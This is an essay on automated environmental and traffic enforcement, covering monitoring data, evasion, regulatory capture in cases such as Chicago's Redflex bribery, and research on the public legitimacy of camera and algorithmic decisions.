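Before China automated its air monitoring stations, local staff handled the readings and passed them to higher levels of government, and city officials had an interest in low numbers. The new equipment sent readings directly to the central government. Cities switched on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this variation to test for a sudden jump in reported pollution on the day of the switch. They repeated the test 654 times.

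Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. Installing a monitor doesn't increase pollution, so the earlier figures were probably too low. If the automated readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and more polluted ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that the old figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

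Automation made it harder to edit the readings, but people could still interfere with the air that reached the sensor. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the inlets of automated stations to filter out dust, and a court later convicted them. Independent monitors can help reveal such tampering. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compared local government stations with monitors at US embassies and consulates and found statistically significant differences. The differences alone do not prove cheating, since air quality varies across a city.

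Some US air pollution monitors run only once every three, six or 12 days on a predictable schedule, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), which investigated whether this led to under-reported pollution. Even accurate readings can give a misleading average if they cover only some days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared the six-day schedule with satellite measurements of haze, which cover the days when the monitors are off.

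The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The average difference was small, under 2%, but it grew when pollution was high and a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. These warnings ask people to drive less and firms to cut emissions, which is good for health on any day, but issuing them mainly on monitored days improves recorded air quality more than actual air quality.

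Part of the pollution moved to unmonitored days, which the official average left out. Running the monitors every day would prevent this. A random schedule would at least stop factories from planning around a published calendar, provided the staff who change the filters kept the dates secret.

### Clearing forest under cloud

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply after DETER began, but farm prices also changed and the government introduced other forest policies, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall DETER caused. Comparing places with many fines to places with few doesn't solve this problem, because officers go where there are more offences.

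*DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover to estimate how enforcement affects deforestation. When clouds cover a municipality, DETER cannot detect new clearings there, so IBAMA gets fewer alerts and sends fewer officers. Clouds therefore change the amount of enforcement without changing how much people want to clear. Rain can also affect clearing directly, for example by making roads impassable, so the researchers had to account for the weather.

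Municipalities that received less enforcement because of cloud cover went on to lose more forest. Assunção and colleagues estimate that enforcement prevented more than 22,000 km² of clearing a year. That is a very large effect, given that Brazil lost about 27,800 km² in 2004, one of the worst years on record. The exact figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it compares the real Amazon with a hypothetical one without any such enforcement. The researchers found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring areas.

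Deforestation could have moved to smaller patches. The original DETER could not reliably detect a clearing under 25 hectares, about 35 football pitches. Someone who wanted 100 hectares of pasture could clear five separate patches of 20 hectares and hope that none triggered an alert. Kalamandeen and colleagues, in *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (2018), found that clearings of less than a hectare spread to many new parts of the region between 2008 and 2014.

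The share of small clearings can grow even if nobody is evading the satellite. Suppose large clearings cover 16,000 km² a year and small ones 4,000 km². If enforcement cuts the large clearings by three-quarters and doesn't affect the small ones, the small ones' share rises from 20% to 50%. If people were switching to small clearings to avoid detection, the total area of small clearings would rise, and a cluster just below 25 hectares would strengthen the evidence. Many small clearings also belong to poor farmers who never needed a large one.

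Brazil has since made it harder to evade detection by clearing small patches. With a detection limit of 3 hectares, someone would have to split 100 hectares into at least 34 separate patches to clear it unseen. But they can still thin a forest gradually by logging or burning under the trees, and this damage is harder to identify than a bare field.

### What inspectors knew in Gujarat

Clouds affected forest clearing because officers used DETER's alerts to decide where to go. Inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat had much less information about factories, but their own choice of targets was still valuable. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state regulator that doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too.

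The plants that received more inspections complied only slightly better. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator decided where to send inspectors, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Using a model of the regulator's behaviour, the researchers estimated that inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

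This is evidence against replacing inspectors' discretion with a rule that treats every factory alike, but not against using a machine to help choose targets. The study also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, partly because plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on them, and that better monitoring would cut emissions. A model that ranks factories could use inspectors' knowledge as well as sensor data. The regulator should still inspect a few plants at random to find polluters that neither the inspectors nor the model suspect.

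Another experiment in Gujarat separated the effect of the sensor from that of the penalty. Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and two colleagues studied about 300 factories in Surat, all with the same kind of continuous particle monitor. Half the factories, chosen at random, joined a market in which each plant needed permits for its emissions and lost money from a deposit if it did not hold enough. The other half stayed under the ordinary rules, which relied on occasional inspections and the threat of closure.

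Emissions were 20% to 30% lower in the market group. Both groups had monitors, so the difference came from how the readings were used. Under the ordinary rules, the regulator could impose severe penalties but seldom did, while the market charged a modest amount for every excess kilogram.

### Alerts without consequences

The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) is much better at finding leaks than at getting them fixed. It uses data from 35 satellite instruments, according to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*. Software and analysts search the data for large plumes, and the UN then notifies the government or company concerned. It had sent more than 5,000 alerts by June 2026, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026).

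Most recipients take no action that the UN can see. The response rate rose from 1% to 12% in about a year, according to *Plug the leaks*, a Down To Earth article on the UN's October 2025 figures. Progress has since slowed, and the rate was 13% in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). The UN wants countries to reach 80% by 2030, a level only ten had achieved.

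A response also doesn't guarantee a repair. By November 2026 the UN had confirmed that governments and companies had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Dividing 46 by the 5,000 alerts would understate the result, because one source can produce many alerts. But some operators might have found and fixed their leaks without an alert, and the UN has no comparison group to show how many.

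Baker reports that the first 41 sources to stop were large, having released an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. A single useful alert can therefore prevent a lot of emissions, even if most alerts get no response.

The UN cannot fine anybody, so national regulators have to make companies act on its methane alerts. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide from the International Energy Agency, suggests deadlines based on the size of the leak and whether it has happened before. A government that adopted these deadlines would also have to decide what happens to a company that misses one.

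#### Unpaid fines in the Amazon

Brazil has long struggled to collect its environmental fines. Offenders can appeal for years, and by most estimates the government has received less than a tenth of the money. This makes DETER's success puzzling at first, since fines that mostly go unpaid should do little to deter offenders.

The explanation is probably that fines were only part of the punishment. Assunção and colleagues use them as a sign that officers were present, not as a measure of money paid. Officers who arrive while people are still clearing can seize chainsaws, tractors and timber, or destroy equipment they cannot remove, so the offender's loss is immediate. Fast alerts matter because officers who arrive a year later find only cattle on the cleared land.

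IBAMA can also embargo land, which forbids anyone to farm the cleared area. It increasingly does this without sending an officer, by matching an alert to a registered property and checking for a permit. It publishes the embargoes, so banks can refuse loans and meat companies can refuse cattle from that land. An embargo therefore costs the landholder money without the government having to collect any.

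Remote embargoes can be misapplied or evaded. A faulty boundary can put an embargo on the wrong farm, and a land grabber who never registered a claim may not appear on the map. Ranchers can also move cattle from an embargoed farm to a clean one before selling them. In 2025 a member of Brazil's Congress introduced a bill to ban embargoes based only on remote detection. Supporters of such limits object that landholders may learn of an embargo only when a bank refuses them a loan. Prior notice and a quick appeal would address much of that objection, but a long notice period would let landholders finish clearing the land.

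#### The American super-emitter programme

The United States designed a program that used methane detections to trigger legal duties for site owners, but suspended it before it had operated for long. Under a 2024 rule, certified outside groups could report very large leaks from oil and gas sites to the EPA. The threshold was 100 kg an hour, measured with an EPA-approved remote method (Marsh, 2024, *EPA's Super Emitter Program*). The EPA would check the report for completeness and errors and then notify the owner, who had to investigate, report back and, where other parts of the rule applied, stop the leak.

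Crossing the threshold was not in itself a violation, because a large plume could come from either a broken valve or lawful maintenance. Only the owner's investigation would show which. The groups also had to tell the EPA in advance how they would identify a site's owner, according to EPA's *How do certified third-party notifiers figure out the owner(s)/operator(s)*.

As of October 2024, no group had applied to take part in the EPA programme. Carbon Mapper, a non-profit, later gained certification and reported seven leaks after two days of flights near Bakersfield, California, in January 2025, according to *Don’t Let Third Parties Call Out Your Super Emitters*, a web page by Qube, which sells monitoring equipment. In July 2025 the EPA, by then under the Trump administration, postponed the programme to 22 January 2027. The Environmental Defense Fund and nine other groups challenged the delay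 in court the same day (*Petition for Review*, 2025).

The EPA confirmed the delay that December in its *Oil and Natural Gas Sector Climate Review* (2025), citing unexpected difficulties in running the programme lawfully and effectively. On 27 October 2026 it proposed abolishing the programme. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency mentions legal concerns, questions whether the programme is necessary, and argues that operators already have other timely information about large leaks. The public can comment until 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026). The programme is due to start in January unless the agency repeals it or postpones it again.

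The EPA (2026) has also called the programme ineffective. It had no notifiers in October 2024 and was on hold by the following July, so there has been little chance to see whether it works. The agency's point about other sources of information is easier to test. *Big Oil's Big Methane is Still a Big Problem*, by the campaign group Earthworks, cites a UN report that put the US response rate to MARS alerts at 2%. American companies may be repairing leaks without telling the UN, but a regulator that relies on them to act voluntarily needs some way to check that they do.

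### Swimming pools in France

French tax officials looking for undeclared swimming pools had an easier task than methane regulators, because pools stay in place and the land registry records who owns the property. Owners have to declare permanent pools, which raise a home's property tax by about €200 a year for a pool of average size. The tax authority used software from Google and the consultancy Capgemini to find pools in aerial photographs and compare them with its records.

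By August 2022, detection software had found 20,356 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax, in a trial covering nine of France's roughly 100 departments. But early versions reportedly had an error rate of about 30% and often mistook solar panels for pools, since both look like blue rectangles from above. The software also missed structures under trees or in shadow.

Officials said they had since reduced these errors, and the authority extended the system to the rest of the country. Staff checked the images before anyone received a bill, so the 30% does not mean that 30% of the tax bills were wrong. Owners also got a letter asking them to declare the pool or explain the mistake, which someone with solar panels could do with one photograph.

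The trial let the authority find a common mistake and retrain the software before using it nationwide. The software was still much less reliable at recognising home extensions than pools, because a rectangle next to a house could be a veranda, a terrace or a tarpaulin.

### When the accused is a company

Large polluters can defend themselves better than most people who receive an automated fine. An oil company can hire an expert to dispute the wind speed used in a methane estimate, and it may be right to do so. If the estimate is 120 kg an hour with an error of 40% either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 72 to 168 kg an hour, and the low end of that range is well below the American threshold. Such challenges make a wrong sanction less likely to stand, but they can also delay a correct one for years.

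Companies can challenge a rule itself as well as an accusation that they broke it. The EPA received several petitions to reconsider its 2024 oil and gas rule, and it cited problems raised in those petitions when it postponed parts of the rule. A driver with a parking ticket has no comparable influence. But some targets of environmental enforcement have no legal department. An embargo can fall on a small farmer who depends on a seasonal loan, and that farmer needs the same notice and help with an appeal as somebody on benefits.

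Missed violations get less attention because their harm is widely spread. A person wrongly fined for speeding knows about the mistake and may complain. Nobody can trace part of a heatwave to one leaking well, so nobody appeals when a leak is missed. An enforcer that learned about its errors only from complaints would hear about nearly all of its false positives but almost none of its false negatives, and might make its system too cautious about flagging violations.

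A missed leak can cost far more than an unnecessary visit. A source that emits a tonne of methane an hour releases 720 tonnes in 30 days. The EPA estimated in 2023 that each tonne does roughly $1,600 of damage, or about $1.15 million in total. If a visit costs $5,000 and would stop such a leak 30 days sooner, checking every alert is worthwhile even when only one in 200 is right, although that error rate would be far too high for issuing fines.

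A regulator could therefore accept many false alerts as long as each one leads only to an inspection, and reserve automatic penalties for companies that ignore an alert. A computer can reliably check whether a company replied by the deadline because, as with a late tax return, it only has to compare dates. Michigan's unread questionnaires show the risk of penalising people for not replying, but a regulator can require oil companies to keep a working address for alerts and to confirm that they received them.

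## Who controls the enforcer

Even an enforcer with accurate sensors can serve the wrong people. It has been captured when it favours the interests of its suppliers, those who profit from its penalties, the politicians who control it, or the people and companies it polices.

Software makes capture easier to hide. A police chief who wanted officers to ticket drivers at 3 mph over the limit instead of 8 would have to tell hundreds of them, and some might object or call a reporter. A camera operator can make the same change by editing one number. The fined driver gets a photograph and a recorded speed, but has no way of knowing that a month earlier there would have been no fine for that speed.

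### Bribes for cameras in Chicago

In Chicago, the camera supplier Redflex captured the red-light camera programme by bribing the official who managed it. John Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner, sat on the committee that recommended hiring the company in 2003. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois says in *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Convicted of Corruption* that he then used his influence to expand Redflex's business with the city until 2011. Redflex hired his friend Martin O'Malley and paid him bonuses as the city added cameras. O'Malley testified that he often put the money in envelopes and gave it to Bills over restaurant meals.

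Prison Legal News' *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago* puts the bribe at $2,000 for each of 384 cameras. Under a 2008 contract, the city paid Redflex $3,900 a month to run each new camera system, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014). At that rate, the bribe for each camera equaled about two weeks of its fees.

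Bills received a 10-year prison sentence (KJZZ, *Red-light Camera Company Redflex Reaches Settlement With DOJ*, 2016). Karen Finley, Redflex's former chief executive, received 30 months (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*). She also pleaded guilty in a similar case in Columbus, Ohio (Route Fifty, *Red-Light Camera Company Finalizes Legal Settlement With Chicago*, 2017).

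Chicago paid Redflex a flat fee for each camera, so the company earned nothing extra from each ticket but had a reason to pay to have more cameras installed. In 2013 the inspector general could not confirm the city's claim that it put cameras at the intersections with the worst crash records.

In 2011, a changed speed setting on one Redflex camera led to 1,618 extra tickets. Redflex's cameras were supposed to ignore any vehicle approaching at less than 15 mph, but for about seven weeks the camera at 119th and Halsted recorded cars moving as slowly as 5 mph. A technician checked the site during those weeks and reported no problem with the setting. The ticketed drivers may well have broken the law, but drivers who did the same thing at other intersections got no ticket.

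The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had lowered the setting on purpose, but could not rule it out. Redflex had kept some maintenance records only on the computers at each intersection. Xerox, which replaced Redflex, erased those records to reuse the computers.

Another fault, a broken detector in a turning lane, may have cost the city about $4.5 million in fines by missing as many as 45,444 violations over four and a half years. A city intent on maximising its revenue would presumably have repaired it. City staff told the inspector general that they had seen their job as keeping the cameras running rather than checking their accuracy. The two departments involved also did not look for patterns in the tickets that drivers had successfully contested.

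### When the contractor reports on itself

A supplier can gain influence without bribery if the government relies on it for information. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) examined the AI phone and seatbelt cameras that the company Jenoptik operates in the Australian state of Victoria. The state's justice department judges Jenoptik by 21 performance measures. It checks a sample of the company's data for some measures but accepts the company's figures for others without verifying them.

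The department also lost track of the software. It approved a change to the AI in March 2024, and Jenoptik tried the new version on two cameras, but the department has no records of what happened after May that year. It could not be certain which version was checking drivers until it approved another in December 2025.

The auditors did not find that this led to wrong fines. Several Jenoptik employees check each case before the police decide whether to issue a fine, and the auditors judged that these checks worked well. Of every 1,000 vehicles photographed, the AI passed 147 to human reviewers. The reviewers sent seven of those to the police, who issued fines for six.

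Those figures also suggest how a contractor that receives a fixed fee and pays the reviewers itself could save money unnoticed. If it adjusted the AI to flag 70 vehicles per 1,000 instead of 147, it would roughly halve the reviewing work. The police might then receive six cases instead of seven, and nobody could find the missing one, because Victoria requires images the AI rejects to be deleted within 24 hours, apart from those kept for monitoring. A fixed fee, which removes the reason to issue too many fines, can still encourage a contractor to look less carefully.

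### Who gets the fines

An enforcer that keeps the money from penalties has a reason not to question them. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that Michigan's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after the state introduced MiDAS, its unemployment fraud software. Kohl is a lawyer who represented some of the people accused, and she takes the figure from an engineering magazine. Someone accused of fraudulently collecting $10,000 in benefits could have to repay that amount and pay a $40,000 penalty. The legislature later cut the penalty to the same amount as the benefits.

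Somebody should have checked the fraud findings when the fund grew 23-fold, but the agency had a financial reason not to. The growth does not prove that Michigan wanted false accusations. Accusing many more people brings in more money whatever the software's designers intended, and some of the money presumably came from people who had committed fraud.

Private companies have a more direct interest when they receive part of each fine. In Suffolk County, New York, the supplier took half of the revenue from red-light tickets, according to Governing, a magazine for public officials. Its article covered *Caution Red Light Cameras Ahead*, a study by the consumer group U.S. PIRG, which counted about 693 American local governments that had red-light cameras or were getting them in 2011.

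Suppose a supplier receives $50 for each speeding ticket. Each month, its cameras record 10,000 drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit and another 3,000 going 9 to 10 mph over. Lowering the ticketing threshold from 10 mph over the limit to 9 mph would earn the supplier another $150,000 a month.

Revenue also influences police ticketing. *Red ink in the rearview mirror* found that counties in North Carolina issued significantly more traffic tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but no fewer after it rose. *Political Economy at Any Speed* found that police in Massachusetts were more likely to fine drivers, and imposed larger fines, in towns that collected less property tax. The revenue motive therefore exists without automation, but automation removes a practical limit on the number of tickets, which is that an officer has to stop every driver who gets one.

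#### Evidence that safety decides where cameras go

The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (2011), in *Road Safety Camera Program*, looked for a revenue motive behind the state's older speed and red-light cameras and found none, concluding that the state had chosen sites to improve safety. Police allowed drivers some leeway above the speed limit, which reduced the number of fines. The companies that checked the evidence earned bonuses for accuracy rather than volume. Camera fines brought in A$211 million in 2009–10, less than half a percent of the state government's revenue.

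The leeway is good evidence that Victoria was not trying to raise as much money as possible. It doesn't show that money never influenced a decision, and a small share of a state's budget could be a large share of a town's.

The D.C. Policy Center found that many speed cameras in Washington, D.C., are placed where speed-related crashes are concentrated. One of those cameras brought in $16.8 million in a year. High revenue is therefore weak evidence that a camera is badly placed, since a busy road where people speed will produce both crashes and fines.

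The evidence for Victoria's newer phone and seatbelt cameras is much weaker. Police said 90% of their recommended sites had a history of crashes linked to distraction or seatbelts, but the 2026 auditors found no crash records for 15 of the 33 sites they sampled. The department had collected no figures on such crashes before the programme began, so it cannot show whether the cameras reduced them.

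The department had expected the share of people breaking the phone and seatbelt rules to halve roughly every year, which would have brought it from 0.69% to about 0.17% in two years. It fell only to 0.47%. In surveys, the share of drivers who admitted using a phone was 52% both before the programme and in 2024. Revenue was about A$89 million, against a forecast of A$81 million. This looks more like poor planning than a scheme to raise money, but the department could have countered suspicion of such a scheme more easily if it had measured crashes as carefully as it measured fines.

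### Yellow lights and a tenth of a second

Critics of red-light cameras often accuse cities of shortening yellow lights to catch more drivers. A yellow light should last long enough for a driver who is too close to stop. If the driver is travelling at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at rate a, stopping takes a distance of vt + v²/(2a). Dividing by v gives the time needed to cover that distance without braking:

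yellow time = t + v/(2a)

American engineers commonly assume a one-second reaction time and braking at 10 feet per second squared. At 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, the formula gives a yellow light of 3.2 seconds. If the yellow lasts only three seconds, a driver who is between 132 and 141 feet from the line when it begins can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the light turns red.

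Chicago's standard for yellow lights is three seconds. WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* (2022) reported that many traffic engineers thought the city's yellows should be longer, and that some yellows were slightly shorter than the standard.

Chicago's best-known yellow-light scandal arose from a change in the rule for accepting camera cases. Redflex had to reject any case in which the camera recorded a yellow of less than 3.0 seconds. When Xerox took over in 2014, the city told it to accept 2.9 seconds. By October the city had issued about 77,000 tickets with a recorded yellow of 2.9 seconds, at $100 each, according to DNAinfo's *IG Report Slams Red Light Camera Program for Poor Management* (2014). The headline of the ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* therefore gets the cause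 wrong. The inspector general found no sign that the city had altered its yellow lights to increase violations at the intersections under review.

Streetsblog Chicago's *CDOT Tells Council Improved Red Light Cameras Might Mean More Tickets* (2014) gives an innocent explanation for the new rule. Traffic signals may vary by a tenth of a second from their set time, and Xerox's software dropped extra digits instead of rounding, so it recorded a 2.99-second yellow as 2.9. The drivers had still entered on red, and most would probably have done so with a few hundredths of a second more yellow. But the city changed the rule without announcing it, so drivers could not know that Redflex would have rejected the same evidence. Some hearing officers dismissed the tickets, and the city agreed to go back to 3.0 seconds.

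There is better evidence that longer yellow lights reduce red-light running. The National Motorists Association, a drivers' lobby group, cites a study which found that an extra 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of yellow cuts it by at least half. According to PolitiFact, several cities in Gwinnett County, Georgia, switched off their cameras in 2009 after crashes and injuries fell, which the cities attributed to an extra second of yellow. A city that depends on the fines has a reason not to lengthen its yellow lights, even if it never shortens them.

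State rules can take that choice away from cities. In 2013, Florida ordered longer minimum yellow lights at intersections with cameras, as Wilson (2013) reported in *Florida changes yellow-light timing laws*. California set new minimums for all its traffic lights but required intersections with cameras to comply by August 2015, two years before the rest, according to the state's transport department (Caltrans, 2018).

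### When the polluter pays the auditor

Companies can capture the enforcer if they choose and pay the people who measure their compliance. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who should visit three times to measure its air and water pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

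Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They studied 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to new rules for two years:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
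3. Independent engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest earned 35,000 or 40,000.

Under the old rules, auditors in 29% of cases reported pollution as within the limit when it was above it. They often chose a figure just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly for the plants that had not hired them. The incentives therefore mattered more than any difference in the auditors' honesty.

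The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, since the plants received them all together. Gujarat had already threatened to disqualify dishonest auditors and barred all auditors from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but those rules had not been enough.

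A factory that chose its own monitoring software could get the same result with a filter. Suppose a chimney emits 100 units of a pollutant for 20 hours and 400 units for four hours. The daily average is 150, above a limit of 120. If the software discards readings over 300 as sensor faults, the average drops to 100 and the factory appears to comply. Some filtering is legitimate because sensors produce false spikes, so a regulator would need to see the discarded readings as well as the average. Sending readings straight to the central government, as China's automated air stations do, would not help if the filter had already removed the high ones.

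### Switching enforcement off

Politicians can use their control of an enforcer to weaken it or direct it at particular groups. Automated systems are easy to switch off. New South Wales turned off 38 of its 141 fixed speed cameras in one morning in 2011, according to CarAdvice's *Victorian speed camera review due in August*, and Ontario has since banned speed cameras. In the United States, the number of red-light camera programmes fell from 540 in 2012 to 469 in December 2014, Claims Journal (2014) reported.

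Switching cameras off is sometimes the right decision. The auditor in New South Wales had found that those 38 cameras had no significant effect on safety. A newly elected government had ordered the audit, so politics played a part, but the previous government had kept the safety and revenue figures for individual cameras secret, according to The Truth About Cars' *Australia* (2011). Houston's voters also lost very little safety by banning red-light cameras. A decision to switch cameras off is more suspect if a government ignores or withholds evidence that they work.

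A government can also weaken enforcement without announcing it. If it raised the speeding tolerance from 5 mph to 15, most fines would stop while the law and the cameras stayed in place. Drivers who no longer got fines would be unlikely to complain.

It is harder to find out whether a government is aiming enforcement at people it dislikes. *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* found that mostly Black and Latino areas of Chicago received more camera tickets per household between 2016 and 2019. It also found more tickets near freeways, so road layout may explain part of the difference. These figures show an unequal burden, but they aren't evidence that officials intended it. The Dutch benefits model was easier to judge because applicants' nationality was one of its inputs. An auditor can test such a model by changing only the nationality in a file and seeing whether the score changes.

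### Fewer people to bribe

Automation can also prevent corruption. Drivers cannot bribe a speed camera, and it does not treat officials' relatives differently. *Political Economy at Any Speed* considers whether officers take into account that a driver votes locally or is likely to contest the fine, neither of which affects a camera's reading. The strongest support comes from China, where reported pollution jumped as soon as automated monitors ended local officials' control over the readings. But that is evidence about false reporting, and there is little direct evidence on whether traffic cameras reduce bribery.

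The Redflex case suggests that some of the bribery may move to the people who buy and configure the machines. A driver who bribes a patrol officer usually escapes one ticket, while Bills could influence contracts for hundreds of cameras. But those contracts left records that investigators could follow, which a thousand small roadside bribes might not.

### What each safeguard would have caught

| Safeguard | Would probably have helped with | Would have missed |
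|---|---|---|
| Flat-fee contract | A supplier lowering a threshold to earn more per ticket | Redflex's bribes for more cameras |
| Revenue paid elsewhere | Michigan's reason to ignore its growing penalty fund | Redflex's bribes |
| Independent type approval | A camera that measures speed badly | The lowered trigger speed in Chicago |
| Public thresholds | Chicago's unannounced 2.9-second rule | False pollution reports in Gujarat |
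| Random re-measurement | False pollution reports in Gujarat | Redflex's bribes and poor camera siting |

A city that pays $46,800 a year to run a camera may be slow to repair it if all the fines go to another part of government. If the fines go to a general fund that also pays for the enforcer, ministers can still base the enforcer's budget on how much it collects.

Type approval means that an independent body tests a camera model before anyone can use it for enforcement. The test provides little information about how an operator later sets up each device. England's motorway cameras had approval, but their supplier's equipment enforced outdated limits for several seconds after the signs changed. Approval of an AI system is useful only if the enforcer knows which version it is running, and for 21 months Victoria could not be sure.

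Chicago's inspector general suggested publishing enforcement thresholds and every change to them. Publishing a threshold can weaken the rule, because drivers who know that fines start at 10 mph over the limit may treat that as the real limit. This matters little for the yellow-light rule, since a driver cannot plan around a tenth of a second. To catch the fault at 119th and Halsted, somebody would also have had to compare the published 15 mph threshold with the speeds on the tickets. Redflex's data included those speeds, so a simple search for anything below 15 mph would have found the fault.

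Random re-measurement is the only safeguard in the table that checks the result directly. If each reading has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of escaping every check. In traffic enforcement, testers could drive past cameras at known speeds, similar to the independent roadside tests of mobile cameras that Victoria's auditors recommended in 2011. The testers must not depend on the company they are checking. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements were in a separate class of auditor and could never compete for the factories' business.

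None of these safeguards would have stopped the bribes in Chicago, because the corruption concerned how many cameras to buy. The city could have made such corruption harder by publishing the crash record behind each proposed site and having officials with no role in the contract approve the site.

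## Why the public accepts or rejects automated enforcement

Many people who suspect that cameras exist to make money still want them on the road. The NI Road Safety Partnership's *Public Attitude Survey 2023/24 Report* (2024) found that 81% of people in Northern Ireland with an opinion agreed that safety cameras deserve support as a way to reduce casualties, and 56% agreed that they are an easy way to make money out of motorists. At least three in ten must have agreed with both. The partnership commissioned the questions about its own cameras, and only 15% of the households it contacted took part, so true support may be lower.

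### Support, payment and obedience

Accepting automated enforcement can mean supporting it, paying its penalties without protest, or obeying the rule when no machine is watching. People often do one of these without the others.

Paying a fine is weak evidence that a driver approves of the enforcement. A driver who thinks a fine is unjust may still pay £50 now rather than risk £100 later. But drivers' perceptions of enforcement can affect how many of them contest their fines. *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* (Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a study by Ward and colleagues in which drivers contested more tickets after seeing a billboard that called the enforcement a speed trap.

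Enforcers can't put a camera on every road, so they most need drivers to obey the law where there are no cameras. In the Northern Ireland survey, 27% of drivers said they slow down only until they pass the camera, and 35% said they slow down for the rest of the journey or on future journeys. The remaining 39% said cameras do not change how they drive, though some of them presumably kept to the limit already.

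Drivers can support speed cameras even if they break the limit themselves. *Excessive speeding now commonplace on UK roads* reports a 2024 survey by the motoring company RAC in which 58% of British drivers admitted breaking the 70 mph motorway limit at least occasionally. The drivers' favourite remedy for speeding was more average-speed cameras.

### Tyler's theory of fair procedure

Deterrence explains why people obey a camera they can see, and the psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of procedural justice offers a reason they might also obey without one. According to the theory, people who think an authority makes its decisions fairly come to believe it has a right to make them. They then feel they ought to follow its rules, and they more readily accept its decisions, even unfavorable ones. Tyler (2003), in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, argues that police can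 force people to obey, but that people follow rules for longer when they "buy into" the decisions.

In a fair procedure, according to Tyler in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, people have a chance to give their side (voice), and the authority applies the rules without bias (neutrality), treats people with respect, and gives them reason to trust its motives.

A speed camera is neutral in that it treats a judge and a teenager alike. But it gives drivers no chance to explain before the fine arrives, and a form letter conveys little respect. In *Camera or cop*, Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 292 drivers to rate police officers and AI cameras that catch people using phones. The drivers rated the police as fairer, especially in listening, showing respect and being polite, though the differences were small to moderate.

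Tyler's evidence includes interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts. *What Is Procedural Justice?* reports that the fairness of the procedure strongly influenced how satisfied they were and what they thought of the authorities. Interviews cannot fully separate cause from effect, since a driver who got a warning may remember the officer as fairer than a driver who got a ticket would.

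*The role of procedural justice and legitimacy in shaping public support* contrasts Tyler's theory with a rival, instrumental one, which holds that people judge the police mainly by results. On this account, the police gain acceptance by catching offenders, controlling crime and sharing their services fairly across communities. One experiment gives some support to the view that results matter more than Tyler's theory suggests. American Facebook users judged decisions to remove or keep posts, and whether they agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they found it more than who had made it.

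### Whether a person or a machine decides

Experiments can separate features that occur together in real systems. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin recruited 599 Americans online and showed each of them 30 short descriptions of government decisions. About half read about decisions by people and the rest about decisions by a computer program. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to release on parole, and between 10% and 50% of them were wrong. Participants rated the legitimacy of each decision from −100 to 100.

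| Who decided | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing it | 9 |
| Program, with citizens told about it | −4 |
| People | −9 |
| Program, with neither oversight nor notice | −26 |

The participants did not object to machines as such, since they rated a program with oversight above human decision-makers. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because the descriptions of their decisions did not mention any oversight. Participants also penalized human errors more heavily, with each extra ten percentage points of mistakes lowering the rating by 15 points for people and 11 for the program.

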